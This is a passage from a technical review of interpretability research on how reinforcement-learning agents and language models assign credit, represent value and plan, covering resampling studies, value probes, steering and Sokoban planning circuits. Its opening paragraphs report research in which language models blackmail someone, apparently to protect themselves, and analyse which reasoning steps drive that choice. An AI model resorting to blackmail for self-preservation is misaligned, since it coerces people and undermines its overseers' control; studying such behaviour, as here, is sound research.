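Bogdan and colleagues acknowledge that they did not fully account for errors the model later corrects or answers it could reach by several routes. A follow-up, *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025), addressed this by resampling repeatedly until an idea stopped reappearing. It applied the method to a scenario in which models blackmail someone, apparently to protect themselves. Statements about self-preservation disappeared after about one to four attempts, and their absence barely changed how often the models chose blackmail. Sentences that planned the blackmail had more effect, whereas all kinds of sentence had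 looked about equally important on the original measure.

The finding about self-preservation is fairly convincing, at least as it applies to the reasons the models wrote down, but the finding about planning is less so. The researchers measured the effect of an idea's absence by selecting continuations in which it never reappeared. A continuation that never mentions a plan for blackmail is unlikely to end in blackmail, regardless of the first sentence's effect.

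They also compared ways of replacing a sentence. Handwritten sentences that discouraged blackmail had little effect on the final decision, while sentences with a similar meaning that the model itself had produced in that context sometimes eliminated blackmail. Any test that inserts unnatural behaviour, including EDGE's random actions, may therefore give misleading results, because a model may ignore or correct a step it would never have taken.

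### How to check an attribution

Blaming a step for an outcome means claiming that the outcome would have been different without it. To test this, a researcher can save the agent and its environment just before the step and restart from there many times, sometimes with the original action and sometimes with another that the agent might plausibly have taken. The difference in average return is the effect of the step. The researcher also has to change steps in pairs or larger groups, because one step can make up for the loss of another. For example, if an agent picks up two keys that open the same door, skipping one pickup doesn't stop it from opening the door. The researcher must also decide whether to let the agent correct for the change in later steps. Both choices are valid, but allowing corrections measures the effect that remains after them, while preventing corrections measures the effect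 without them.

Few studies come close to this, partly because it takes so many reruns. Sampling a hundred continuations for each of 144 sentences means 14,400 continuations for one solution, and many websites cannot be restarted at all. Researchers could start with fewer reruns by inserting a possible cause themselves. Some runs in the benchmark by Chen and colleagues contain malicious instructions hidden in a tool's output, and rerunning the agent without them would show whether they caused the unsafe action. Tracing a habit to a reward in training is harder still, since someone would have to retrain the agent without that reward and see whether the habit still formed.

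Sometimes no single step is responsible for an outcome, but a method that ranks steps will still put one first. Macar and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint towards a wrong answer, such as a statement that a professor favoured it. They chose 40 solutions in which the model gave that answer without mentioning the hint, then copied longer and longer portions of each into a prompt without the hint. The model became more likely to give the wrong answer as the copied portion grew, usually without a jump at any one sentence.

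## Value estimates inside the network and whether they govern the choice

Assigning credit for an outcome usually requires values, which researchers often estimate from outside the agent by collecting runs or training a second network. Some agents also contain their own value estimates. Classifiers have no true counterpart, since even the closest match, a classifier's confidence in its label, concerns the answer it is giving now, whereas a value concerns rewards that depend on what the agent does later.

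An internal value estimate would make a good explanation of an agent's choice if it drove that choice. For example, the agent might have picked up the key because it estimated a return of 0.59 with the key and 0 without it. Value estimates drive the choices of a Q-learning agent by design, because it compares its action values and normally takes the action with the highest. In an actor-critic agent, the policy output alone determines the action, so the critic's estimate can explain the action only if the policy relies on similar information.

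### Actors and critics learn different things

In the CoinRun network, the policy (the actor) and the value estimate (the critic) share most of their layers and therefore many features. *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcin, McInroe and colleagues, 2025) compares shared networks like this one with separate networks for the actor and the critic. It covers PPO and two related algorithms, trained on Procgen, a set of 16 games with many levels each.

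They then measured mutual information, which is how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. For PPO, separating the networks changed the information in each one's internal representation as follows, compared with the shared network:

| Information about | Actor | Critic |
|---|---|---|
| Which training level the agent is in | −20% | +35% |
| The return still to come | +37% | +41% |
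| The action taken between two successive steps | +23% | −48% |
| Whether two representations come from successive steps | −96% | +324% |

The actor specialises in what distinguishes one action from another, and the critic in how the situation will develop. Garcin and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary agent that accepts or rejects parts on an assembly line. It earns more for correct decisions, and the episode ends if it accepts a defective part. Acting well requires only information about whether the current part is defective, while predicting the return of a policy that never makes mistakes requires only the number of parts left. If each correct decision earns 1 and there is no discounting, three remaining parts are worth 3 whether the next one is good or defective.

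The most compact representation that predicts this value perfectly therefore lacks the information the agent needs to choose an action. An agent with only this representation would do best to reject every part, since this at least keeps the episode going. The example concerns state values. Action values would differ between accepting and rejecting, so they are the better candidate for explaining a choice.

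The separate actor gained 37% more information about the return, even though nothing trained it to predict the return. Garcin and colleagues found that the actor extracted about the same fraction of the available information as before, but that the observations contained more. The critic's estimates influence how the policy changes during training, and so which situations the agent visits. A probe may therefore find more value information in a policy network simply because the agent has moved to situations where the return is easier to predict.

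### Two futures with the same value

Even an action value that drives the choice may say little about what the agent expects to happen. Suppose the key opens several things, all of which the agent would reach at step 5:

| Future after picking up the key | Calculation | Action value |
|---|---|---|
| Opens the red door, reward 1 | $0.9^5\times1$ | 0.59 |
| Opens the blue door, reward 1 | $0.9^5\times1$ | 0.59 |
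| Opens a chest that contains 2 half the time and otherwise nothing | $0.9^5\times\tfrac12\times2$ | 0.59 |

Someone who sees only the 0.59 cannot tell which of these futures it stands for. *What Did You Think Would Happen?* (Yau, Russell and Hadfield, 2020) proves that explanations of an agent's intended outcome cannot, in general, be recovered from its values after ordinary training. In the paper's example, an agent moves from $s_0$ to either $s_1$ or $s_2$. In either state, one action earns 2 and the other earns 1. Both first moves therefore have an action value of 2, and the value of $s_0$ is 2 whichever path the agent will take.

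The example supports a narrower conclusion than the theorem suggests. An observer who has all the action values and a model of the environment can trace both paths, because the values at $s_1$ and $s_2$ show which action the agent would take there. Only the tie at $s_0$ is unresolved, and an agent that breaks ties at random may not be aiming for a particular outcome. In the game with the doors, the observer could also follow the agent's highest-valued actions and see which door it reaches. The proof is convincing when the observer has only a single value, or has the values but no model of the environment.

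Yau and colleagues reply that simulating the agent shows what will happen, which may differ from the outcomes on which its learned values are based. One of their blackjack agents learned from a small, fixed set of recorded games and stopped drawing cards too early. Its values reflected an exaggerated risk of going over 21, and a simulation with a fair deck would not have revealed this.

Their solution is to record expected futures during training. For each state and action, a "belief map" $\mathbf{H}(s,a)$ holds the discounted number of times the agent expects to visit every other state and action. Whenever Q-learning updates an action value, the same rule updates the map, with a marker for the current visit in place of the reward:

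$$\mathbf{H}_{\text{new}}(s,a)=(1-\alpha)\,\mathbf{H}_{\text{old}}(s,a)+\alpha\left(\mathbf{1}_{s,a}+\gamma\,\mathbf{H}_{\text{old}}(s',b^*)\right)$$

Here $\mathbf{1}_{s,a}$ is 1 at the current state and action and 0 elsewhere, $s'$ is the next state, and $b^*$ is the action with the highest value there. Multiplying every entry by its reward and adding up turns this into the Q-learning update. If the map and the action values both start at zero, they therefore stay consistent throughout training:

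$$Q(s,a)=\sum_{s'',a''}\mathbf{H}(s,a)[s'',a'']\;R(s'',a'')$$

Nobody can work backwards from the value to the agent's future, because the equation gives one number for a sum with one unknown for each pair of state and action. In the game with two doors, the map for picking up the key would have 0.59 at whichever door the agent opens, so the two futures would look different.

The guarantee holds for tables of values but not for deep networks, which start from random weights, though Yau and colleagues report that the method still works well for them. A more basic limitation is that the agent does not use the map to choose actions and would act identically without it. The map records which experiences produced the values, and calling it the agent's belief or intention is an interpretation.

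The proof also doesn't apply to the network's activations. A network that outputs 0.59 for picking up the key may represent the red door in an earlier layer, where a probe could find it. Yau and colleagues exclude such internal computations from their analysis.

### Value signals in language models

A language model has no value output, but there is some reason to expect value information inside one. Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, point to an idealized policy that maximizes return while staying as random as it can. For such a policy,

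$$\log\pi^*(a\mid s)=\frac{Q^*(s,a)-V^*(s)}{\tau},$$

where $\tau$ sets how much the policy favours randomness, and $Q^*$ and $V^*$ include a bonus for it. The probabilities of two actions then reveal the difference between their values, and the most probable action is always the most valuable. Xu and colleagues offer this only as motivation, since real language models need not behave like the ideal.

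In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024) looked for value signals in Llama 3 70B as it learned a small task from its prompt. In each of 30 episodes, Llama went left or right to reach one of two states, then left or right again to receive a reward. The first choice never earned a reward directly. Llama did much better than chance, and a Q-learning model described its choices better than a model based only on immediate rewards.

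They then trained sparse autoencoders on the activations and compared the features with the temporal-difference error, the surprise that drives each update in Q-learning:

$$\delta_t=r_t+\gamma\max_bQ(s_{t+1},b)-Q(s_t,a_t)$$

The best match, a feature in block 34 of 80, had a correlation of 0.58 with this error. Switching it off made the model perform worse and act less like a Q-learner. In a second task, Llama predicted the moves of Q-learning agents in a five-by-five grid. Switching off four features, each with a correlation of at least 0.75 with the error, made its predictions clearly worse.

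These experiments show that the features matter for the task, but not that they compute a temporal-difference error. The researchers picked the best match from many features, and anything that responds to unexpected events would correlate with $\delta_t$. For comparison, they switched off the features least correlated with the error, which may have had little to do with the task. A stricter comparison would switch off a feature that is just as active but tracks only the immediate reward. Features resembling a temporal-difference error, with a correlation of up to 0.60, also appeared in a third task, where Llama learned the layout of a network of states without any rewards. The signal may therefore reflect predictions about states in general rather than about return.

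*Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (Choi, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) uses such information in training. Reinforcement learning for language models often subtracts the expected reward from the actual reward, and PPO trains a critic about as large as the policy to estimate the expected reward. Choi and colleagues instead train a linear probe to predict the model's average success rate on a prompt. The probe's inputs are the policy's activations near the end of the prompt and near the end of the reasoning, and the uncertainty of the words the policy generated. To avoid biasing the training, the method samples two answers to each prompt and uses the activations from one to predict the expected reward for the other.

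Across four models and five sets of tasks, the probe had a smaller average error than separately trained critics in 16 of the 20 combinations and a higher correlation with the true success rate in 18. On maths problems with Qwen3-4B, the probe's correlation was 0.87, compared with 0.68 for the critic. On coding problems, the figures were 0.61 and 0.06.

The comparison favours the probe, because the critic saw only the prompt. When Choi and colleagues restricted the probe to activations from the prompt in the same maths setting, its correlation fell to 0.57, below the critic's, though its average error was still slightly lower than the critic's. The uncertainty of the generated words alone gave a correlation of 0.78. Much of what the probe detects may therefore be signs that an attempt is going badly, rather than a forecast made before the attempt begins. The probe also estimates the chance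 of success on a whole problem, not the value of one action over another, and the model does not use this estimate when it answers.

Xu and colleagues tested whether a model's internal value estimates affect its behaviour. They trained a small network to predict success from a layer's activations and found that it needed fewer than 1% of the coordinates, which they call value neurons. They then set the top 1% to zero in a 7-billion-parameter model, one layer at a time. Across the four layers they tried, accuracy on maths problems fell from 75.2% to an average of 20.3%. Zeroing random neurons made almost no difference. In one of the four layers, zeroing the value neurons left factual recall largely intact.

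A collapse in accuracy is ambiguous, though. If the model used the neurons as an estimate of success, lowering the estimate should make it do something specific, such as abandon an approach or check its work. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the chosen neurons may overlap with coordinates that simply have large activations. The neurons predicted success only slightly better than question length did (average AUC of 0.67 versus 0.62).

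### When the probe is right and the agent is wrong

Testing whether value governs choice requires knowing the value of each available action and which action the agent takes. Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Represented but Not Used*, collected both for the language models Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-32B and GPT-OSS-20B. They first asked why some agents go back and forth between the same two places. These agents' activations contained an accurate map of what they had seen, so a poor representation of their surroundings did not seem to be the problem.

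Their first environment, Grid, has 1,400 maps of five by five cells. At each step the agent sees only the four neighbouring cells, though the prompt lists everything it has seen so far, and it has 24 steps to reach the goal. The second, WebShop, is a simulated online shop in which the agent searches and clicks for up to 15 steps. The reward, between 0 and 1, depends on how well the product the agent buys matches the instructions.

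The researchers had to define value differently in the two environments. In Grid, the value of a move is

$$V(s,a)=-d_{\mathcal{M}(s)}(s_a,g),$$

where $s_a$ is the cell the move leads to, $g$ is the goal, and $d_{\mathcal{M}(s)}$ is the length of the shortest path on the map so far, with unseen cells treated as free. This value doesn't depend on how the agent would continue. A linear probe predicts it for all four moves from the activations at the last token of the prompt.

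In WebShop, the value of clicking on a product is the expected final reward if the same model then carries on. The researchers estimated it by averaging 40 sampled continuations:

$$\hat{Q}^\pi(s,a)=\frac{1}{40}\sum_{c=1}^{40}R^{(c)}(s,a)$$

The comparison covers two or three products that the model chose across repeated samples of its next action. A probe takes the difference between the activations at two products' identifiers in the prompt and predicts which product has the higher value.

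Simple rules served as baselines for the probes. In Grid, the rule was to minimize the distance to the goal while ignoring obstacles, and the probe did better where a known obstacle required a detour. In WebShop, the rule was TF-IDF, which scores the word overlap between the product and the instructions and gives rare words more weight. TF-IDF was already a strong predictor, and the probe ordered about 80% of pairs correctly.

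Luo and colleagues then checked the probe and the model's choice in the same states. These are the percentages of states in which each was right (where "right" means choosing the action with the highest value):

| Environment and model | Both right | Only the agent right | Only the probe right | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, Qwen2.5-7B | 39.6 | 1.8 | 58.3 | 0.3 |
| Grid, GPT-OSS-20B | 62.2 | 0.1 | 37.5 | 0.2 |
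| Grid, Qwen2.5-32B | 64.0 | 0.2 | 34.2 | 1.6 |
| WebShop, Qwen2.5-7B | 40.4 | 8.3 | 43.9 | 7.4 |
| WebShop, GPT-OSS-20B | 42.5 | 12.7 | 39.8 | 5.0 |
| WebShop, Qwen2.5-32B | 40.4 | 9.5 | 39.8 | 10.3 |

The probe was right while the agent was wrong in 34.2% to 58.3% of Grid states and 39.8% to 43.9% of WebShop states. Luo and colleagues call this value-policy dissociation.

In Grid, the imbalance between the two kinds of disagreement adds little information. The probe was right at least 97.9% of the time, so nearly every mistake by the agent had to fall in the "only the probe right" column. The WebShop figures are more informative. The three models chose the better product 48%, 52% and 50% of the time when the probe was right, and 53%, 72% and 48% of the time when it was wrong. An agent that relied on the ordering the probe reads should do better when that ordering is correct, and none of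 the three clearly did.

The WebShop states are not typical, however, because the researchers kept only those in which repeated sampling produced at least two different products. The model was therefore already somewhat undecided in these states. An agent's value estimate might have more influence where one product is clearly better.

### From reading value to changing the choice

If the value estimate is present but has little influence on the choice, strengthening it might improve the agent. Steering along the probe's direction is the obvious way to do this, but it can fail because the rest of the network may not use the direction that the probe reads. *OLIVIA* (2026) points out that a language model chooses among a fixed list of actions using a linear score for each action, computed from the last layer's activations. Information in an earlier layer affects the choice only if later layers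 use it in a way that changes those scores.

Suppose a network has two activations, $h_1=v+n$ and $h_2=n$, where $v$ is the value and $n$ is unrelated noise. The best probe computes $h_1-h_2$, which gives $v$ exactly. But if the later layers use $h_1+h_2$, steering along the probe's direction doesn't affect the output, because it raises one activation and lowers the other by the same amount, leaving their sum unchanged.

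Luo and colleagues therefore reversed the prediction. Their method, Natural Value Transport, learns how the activations change when the value changes. For each pair $i$ of training examples, let $\Delta v_i$ be the difference in value and $\Delta h_i$ the difference in activations. They fit a matrix $B$ that minimizes

$$\sum_iw_i\lVert\Delta h_i-B\,\Delta v_i\rVert^2+\lambda\lVert B\rVert^2,$$

where $w_i$ weights the pairs and $\lambda$ keeps $B$ small. In WebShop, each $\Delta v_i$ is a single number. Setting the derivative to zero gives

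$$B=\frac{\sum_iw_i\,\Delta v_i\,\Delta h_i}{\sum_iw_i\,\Delta v_i^2+\lambda},$$

a weighted sum of the activation differences in which pairs with a larger gap in value count for more. In the made-up network, $B$ would point along $h_1$ alone, and steering that way would work.

For Grid, the two prompts in each pair differed only in whether one cell was blocked, and $\Delta v_i$ was the change in the probe's estimated distances for the four moves. To steer, the researchers add $\alpha B\,\delta v$ to the activations, where $\delta v$ is the desired change in value. In WebShop, they add half of this vector to one product's tokens and subtract half from the other's.

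They measured how fast the agent's preference for the probe's favoured action grew with $\alpha$. Steering along the probe's direction by the amount the probe implied had little effect. Making this edit as large as the Natural Value Transport edit strengthened the effect in some layers, so the original edit was weak partly because it was small. Natural Value Transport had a more consistent effect, mostly in later layers. Random directions and a scrambled version of the method did not reproduce this effect.

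Finally, they let the probe pick the action to favour at each step and used Natural Value Transport to push the agent towards it:

| Environment and model | Runs | Outcome without steering | Outcome with steering | Choices changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, Qwen2.5-7B | 100 | 0.140 | 0.300 | 24.2% |
| Grid, GPT-OSS-20B | 100 | 0.580 | 0.640 | 16.9% |
| Grid, Qwen2.5-32B | 100 | 0.590 | 0.680 | 37.3% |
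| WebShop, Qwen2.5-7B | 671 | 0.473 | 0.501 | 42.3% |
| WebShop, GPT-OSS-20B | 503 | 0.417 | 0.458 | 16.5% |
| WebShop, Qwen2.5-32B | 454 | 0.358 | 0.452 | 55.1% |

The outcome is the success rate in Grid and the average reward in WebShop. All six results improved, though six extra successes in 100 maps could easily be due to chance. Fewer invalid actions may also have contributed to the gains. In Grid, the procedure replaced moves into known obstacles or off the board with the highest-scored valid move. In the WebShop runs with the largest gain, the share of invalid actions fell from 9.7% to 6.2%.

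### Whose value is it?

The improvement shows that the probe's information is useful, but not that the model had computed the value. A researcher chose what the probe predicts, and the probe can learn to combine facts that the network represents separately. In WebShop, the activations at a product's identifier might represent its colour, its price and the customer's request. A probe trained on the rewards could learn to combine these into a value that the model never computes.

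The Grid result is harder to dismiss in this way. A linear probe could read each cell's distance to the goal, even where the path required a detour. The length of such a path isn't a simple sum of facts about individual cells, so the network has probably computed some of it. But the distance may be part of a general representation of the map rather than an evaluation of moves. Researchers could check by training the same probe to read the distance to an arbitrary non-goal cell. If it did equally well, the original result would be only weak evidence that the network estimates value.

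The researchers' standard for a wrong move is also debatable. They treat unseen cells as free, but an agent that prefers a longer route through known cells may be cautious rather than mistaken. The standard may therefore overcount errors, though caution can't explain the agents that shuttled between two cells.

Natural Value Transport raises a similar doubt about whether value causes the choice. Marking a cell as blocked changes the value of a move, but it also changes whether the model represents an obstacle there. The learned edit includes everything that changed, as Luo and colleagues acknowledge for the prompts. It may therefore steer the agent by making the model represent an obstacle, even if value has no effect on the choice.

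A cleaner test would change value in several unrelated ways. In Grid, a researcher could block a cell, move the goal, or offer a bonus for passing through a cell. If an edit learned from blocked cells also had the right effect on choices involving bonuses, that would be good evidence of a common value signal. If it worked only for obstacles, it would more likely be acting on a representation of obstacles. In WebShop, the researchers could use TF-IDF to pick the product to favour, then steer the model towards it with the same method. If rewards rose just as much, the value read from the activations would not be needed to explain the gain.

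Removing the value information would test whether the agent normally uses it. If the agent's choices got no worse, "not used" would be accurate. If they got much worse, the value would matter, but something else, such as a tendency to repeat earlier actions, would sometimes override it. The Grid results are compatible with this second possibility, since the agents picked the best move in 41% to 64% of states, more often than random moves would. A similar conflict occurs in a chess-playing network whose value output sometimes rates another move above the one its policy plays.

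## Search inside a Sokoban-playing network

A planning agent forms possible courses of action, predicts their consequences and uses the predictions to choose. Some game-playing programs are designed to do this. MuZero, for example, has a model of how the game responds to moves and a built-in search procedure that tries out moves in the model. Model-free reinforcement learning provides neither a model nor a search procedure. It trains only a policy and, usually, a value estimate, so the network might learn only a large collection of habits.

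### Extra thinking time

Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes across a grid onto targets. The player can't pull a box, so pushing one into a corner can make the level unsolvable. The levels in this research have four boxes, four targets and a playable area of eight by eight squares. The agent gets rewards for pushing boxes onto targets and a small penalty for every step.

Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, trained a network called a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM, or DRC, to play the game. A ConvLSTM is an LSTM whose memory forms a grid, with a position for each square of the board. It updates every position using the same small sets of weights, called kernels, which cover that position and its immediate neighbours. The version that researchers have studied most has three layers and runs them three times, in three "ticks", before each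 move:

$$s_t=f(f(f(s_{t-1},i_t),i_t),i_t)$$

Here $i_t$ is the encoded picture of the board, $s_t$ is the memory after step $t$, and $f$ is one pass through the three layers. Nothing in this design is specific to planning. After a billion training steps, the network solved 99% of unseen levels. A value iteration network, whose structure copies a planning algorithm, solved 56%, and an LSTM without the grid solved 74%.

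Guez and colleagues then forced the trained network to stand still for up to ten steps at the start of each level. It solved about 5% more of the medium-difficulty levels, while the LSTM without a grid showed no gain. A planner should benefit from more time to plan, so they counted this as a sign of planning. They call their approach behaviourist because it defines planning by what the agent does. But the improvement alone isn't enough to establish planning, since it could also come from the network's memory taking a few steps to settle or from information needing time to cross the board.

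### What would count as planning

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked inside a DRC network for more direct evidence. They define planning as forming plans, evaluating them by predicting their consequences, and letting them influence actions. The agent doesn't need a separate model of the environment, as long as it predicts consequences somehow.

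The researchers had to guess what form a plan would take. One possibility was a list of moves, such as left, left, up. To test this, they trained probes to predict the agent's action one to ten steps ahead, but these did only slightly better than probes that took the board itself as input.

A map of future moves worked much better. For every square, the concept $C_A$ records the direction from which the agent will next step onto it, and $C_B$ records the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Either can also take the value "never". The probe reads a single step, but training it required whole runs, because the researchers could fill in the correct map for step 1 only after watching the agent finish the level.

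The smallest probes read only the 32 activations at one square's position in one layer. For comparison, Bush and colleagues trained similar probes on the contents of the board. These are the results for the second layer, as F1 scores (which penalise both missed cases and false alarms) averaged over the four directions and "never":

| Concept | Squares the probe reads | From the activations | From the board |
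|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's next approach, $C_A$ | 1 | 0.86 | 0.23 |
| Agent's next approach, $C_A$ | 9 | 0.89 | 0.46 |
| Next box push, $C_B$ | 1 | 0.93 | 0.25 |
| Next box push, $C_B$ | 9 | 0.95 | 0.52 |

The activations at one square clearly contain information about what the agent will do there. But the comparison with a linear probe that sees only one or nine squares of the board is a weaker test than it looks, because such a probe has almost no chance of working out a route. The comparison shows that the network, rather than the probe, computed this information, but the network may have done so without planning.

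To watch plans form, the researchers held the agent still for five steps, which gave it 15 extra ticks, and read the map after each tick. Over 1,000 episodes, the map matched the agent's later behaviour more closely as the ticks went on. In individual levels, arrows spread forward from the boxes and backward from the targets until they met.

They also built levels with a trap. One box and target are next to each other at the entrance to a corridor, and another box and target are at the far end. Pushing the nearer box straight onto its target blocks the corridor. The agent solved at least half of the levels with no extra steps when the corridor was two squares long, but needed two extra steps to reach that rate at ten squares and three at fourteen. This fits a plan that grows backward from the far end, although any signal that travels a few squares per tick would need more time in a longer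 corridor.

The evidence that the network evaluates its plans is weaker, because it consists mostly of selected examples. In some levels, the map first shows a short route that can't work, perhaps because the agent could never get behind the box, and later shows a longer one instead. When two boxes have routes to the same target, one of the routes changes. When the researchers added a wall across a planned route, the route on the map changed to go around it. When they removed a wall to open a shortcut, the map included the shortcut in only some levels. Unworkable routes evidently tend to disappear, but the examples don't show what removes them.

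### Rewriting the plan

To test whether the map influences behaviour, Bush and colleagues edited it by shifting the activations at a chosen square along the probe's direction for "up", "never" or another class. They used levels with a short route and a long one, and tried to make the agent choose the long one. In some levels the route was the agent's own, and in others it was a box's. Each type had 200 levels, made by rotating and reflecting 25 designs.

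At every step, they marked the short route "never". They also placed one arrow at the start of the long route until the agent followed it. An edit succeeded if the agent solved the level by the long route. As a control, they used random directions scaled to a similar size. The success rates, in percent, were:

| Layer edited | Agent's route | Agent's route, random control | Box's route | Box's route, random control |
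|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6 | 33.7 | 56.2 | 31.5 |
| 2 | 90.1 | 29.8 | 72.7 | 30.9 |
| 3 | 98.8 | 27.8 | 80.6 | 4.1 |

The random directions succeeded surprisingly often in most cases, and their results varied widely between directions. Disturbing the short route is sometimes enough, so the result for box routes in layer 1 is much less impressive than the one in layer 3.

The edit to the agent's path succeeded considerably less often when it did not also mark the short route "never", so it may have acted partly like a wall. A wall would explain why the agent abandoned the short route, but the edit placed only one arrow on the long one. In the examples that Bush and colleagues show, the network filled in the rest of the long route itself, as it would if it had formed a new plan around the edit.

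Another 200 levels had a blocked-corridor trap, and the agent solved none of them without extra time. Adding a single arrow that showed the agent walking into the corridor could make it solve such levels, depending on the layer and the strength of the edit. This is better evidence than the gain from extra time alone, because it shows that a specific piece of the plan can substitute for the extra time.

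Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, wanted a harder test than hand-built levels. They trained their own DRC network, ran it on difficult levels from the standard collection, and tried to change one move at a time. Edits to a box's direction worked in 49.3% of cases. Some failed because the new direction would have trapped the box, so the researchers also checked whether any of the three alternative directions worked, and at least one did in 82.5% of cases. For the agent's own direction, the two figures were 7.1% and 20.7%. The plan for the boxes therefore has much more influence on ordinary play than the plan for the agent's steps, a difference that the hand-built levels did not show.

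The plan also helps explain why the agent sometimes walks in a circle early in a level without touching a box, even though every step reduces its reward. The box map was less accurate at the start of these circles (an F1 of 51%) than at other steps (68%), and it improved faster during them. Forcing the agent to stand still for six steps at the start of a level removed about three quarters of the early circles. When the researchers trained new networks with a lower penalty for standing still, waiting replaced much of the circling. The agent seems to be delaying its next push while the plan improves.

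### How the network builds a route

Probes can find a plan without showing how the network made it. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) worked out much of that process from the network's weights.

The network's memory has 96 channels, 32 in each layer, and each channel is a grid of numbers that matches the board. Taufeeque and colleagues inspected all of them and classified 59 as path channels. Twenty represent the boxes' moves, ten represent the agent's moves, and 29 combine several directions. A strong activation at a square in a "box right" channel means the agent will push a box right from that square. Some channels cover roughly the next ten steps and others cover pushes further ahead, so the plan can include two pushes in different directions from the same square. The other 37 channels include some for targets and for the agent's next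 action, and 21 that the researchers couldn't interpret.

Because each direction has its own channels, the kernels connecting them are also interpretable. The kernels that process the board image start short paths beside boxes and targets. Extension kernels then copy an activation from one square to the next, forward from a box or backward from a target. Other kernels copy it into the channel for another direction, which produces a turn. These kernels are weaker, so paths tend to run straight until something blocks them.

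Obstacles produce negative activations in the path channels. The extension kernels also spread these along the path, so the activations for a route that runs into a wall weaken from its end back to its beginning. When two directions are active at the same square, each inhibits the other and the stronger one remains, which Taufeeque and colleagues call winner-takes-all.

The extension kernels also form part of a world model. The "box right" kernels shift activation one square to the right, which matches how far a push to the right moves a box.

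### A short route by hand

A simplified version with made-up numbers shows how these parts work together. Suppose a target lies four squares below a box, while a wall stands two squares to the box's right. At each tick, every free square on a path adds half the activation of each neighbour along the path to its own:

$$v_{\text{new}}(i)=v(i)+\tfrac12v(i-1)+\tfrac12v(i+1)$$

The box's square starts with 1 in both the "down" and "right" channels. The square above the target starts with 1 in the "down" channel, because a push down from there would move the box onto the target. The wall has a fixed value of −2. The target and the squares behind the box count as 0, so that the path doesn't spread past its ends.

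| Tick | Down, box's square | Down, one below | Down, two below | Down, above the target | Right, box's square | Right, beside the wall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 0.75 | −1 |

After one tick, the path from the box has met the path from the target. After two ticks, every square on the way down has the same strong activation. To the right, the wall makes the neighbouring square's activation negative at the first tick, and that square lowers the activation at the box's square at the second. If each direction subtracts the other's activation at the box's square, "down" has $1.25-0.75=0.5$ and "right" has $0.75-1.25=-0.5$, so the agent should push the box down.

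This calculation produces a complete path to the target without ever adding up the reward for a whole route. Each square uses only its neighbours and the competing direction.

### Does the real network work this way?

Taufeeque and colleagues tested the path channels by erasing what they had stored from the previous step and letting the network recompute them from the current board. This reduced the share of medium-difficulty levels the network solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% when they did the same to the other 37 channels. Erasing a random 37 of the path channels still caused a fall of 41.3%, so the number of channels doesn't fully explain the difference.

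They also edited the channels directly to change the agent's next move. These are the success rates, with the earlier probes for comparison:

| What they edited | Success |
|---|---|
| Box channels | 86.3% |
| Box probe | 82.5% |
| Agent channels | 53.2% |
| Agent probe | 20.7% |
| Box and agent channels together | 88.1% |
| Channels for the next action | 98.9–99.7% |

The near-perfect scores in the last row are unsurprising, because those channels feed almost directly into the output. The more useful result is that the probes did worse, probably because they also give weight to channels that only correlate with the plan. The agent channels score lower than the box channels partly because they matter only when the agent isn't pushing a box, and the test also included cases where it was.

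To test the pruning mechanism, the researchers looked for moments when a planned square lost more than half its activation just after a neighbouring square had become negative. They made the negative value positive and ran the step again. This prevented the loss 85.1% of the time in the long-range channels. The figure was 48.9% in the short-range channels, perhaps because winner-takes-all also weakens activations there. In a level with two equally good routes, removing the kernels through which "down" and "right" inhibit each other left both routes active.

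The mechanism also explains why the network fails on large boards. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues tested the network on zigzag levels of increasing size. It solved them up to 15 by 15 squares but failed from 16 by 16 onward, however much time it had to compute. The later paper shows that activation fades as a path gets longer. Multiplying the kernels that maintain and extend the plan by 1.2 let the network solve zigzags of up to 25 by 25, and a winding level of 40 by 40, without retraining. The main text gives the factor for the largest level as 1.4, but the appendix describes success with 1.2 and shows a plan stuck in a loop at 1.4. The final layers accept only boards of the original size, so the researchers replaced them with a small probe that reads the next action from the memory.

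This is an impressive prediction from an account of the weights, since the network trained only on 10-by-10 boards, counting the outer walls. The process is also delicate, because a small increase in strength extends the plan, but a larger one can leave the network unable to abandon a bad route.

Taufeeque and colleagues checked four more networks, trained from different random starting weights. Using an automatic method, they found between 28 and 36 channels in each network that follow boxes or the agent. All four networks had similar extension kernels, and most had the winner-takes-all pattern. The check compared the structure of the weights, so it doesn't show that the same edits would have the same effects in these networks.

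The account is incomplete even for the main network. The extension pattern is clear when the researchers average many kernels, but most individual kernels depart from it. The researchers also cannot explain when the network switches from one box to another, or why moving the agent by one square sometimes changes the chosen plan. These gaps are serious because pushing the boxes in the wrong order can make a Sokoban level unsolvable.

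### Search or a local rule?

In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues defined search as generating several possible plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and selecting the plan with the highest value. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network doesn't do this. They couldn't find a value for each plan in the activations. The thinking time a level required also didn't correlate with the number of positions examined by A*, a standard search algorithm.

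The 2025 paper is more favourable to the idea that the network searches. It argues that the path activations act somewhat like action values, because they rise on routes that reach a target, fall on routes that hit an obstacle, and determine which of two routes the network keeps. It also calls the network a mesa-optimizer, a trained system that pursues a goal of its own through internal reasoning.

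One experiment shows that these "values" leave out route length. The researchers made a level with a route of 13 squares and another of 7, and set the network's initial memory so that both routes were drawn except for the last two squares of each. The network chose the longer route. When the longer route was missing three squares and the shorter one two, it chose the shorter. It therefore seems to favour whichever route connects sooner or more strongly. In ordinary play this is usually the shorter one, so the agent appears to compare lengths even though the mechanism doesn't measure them.

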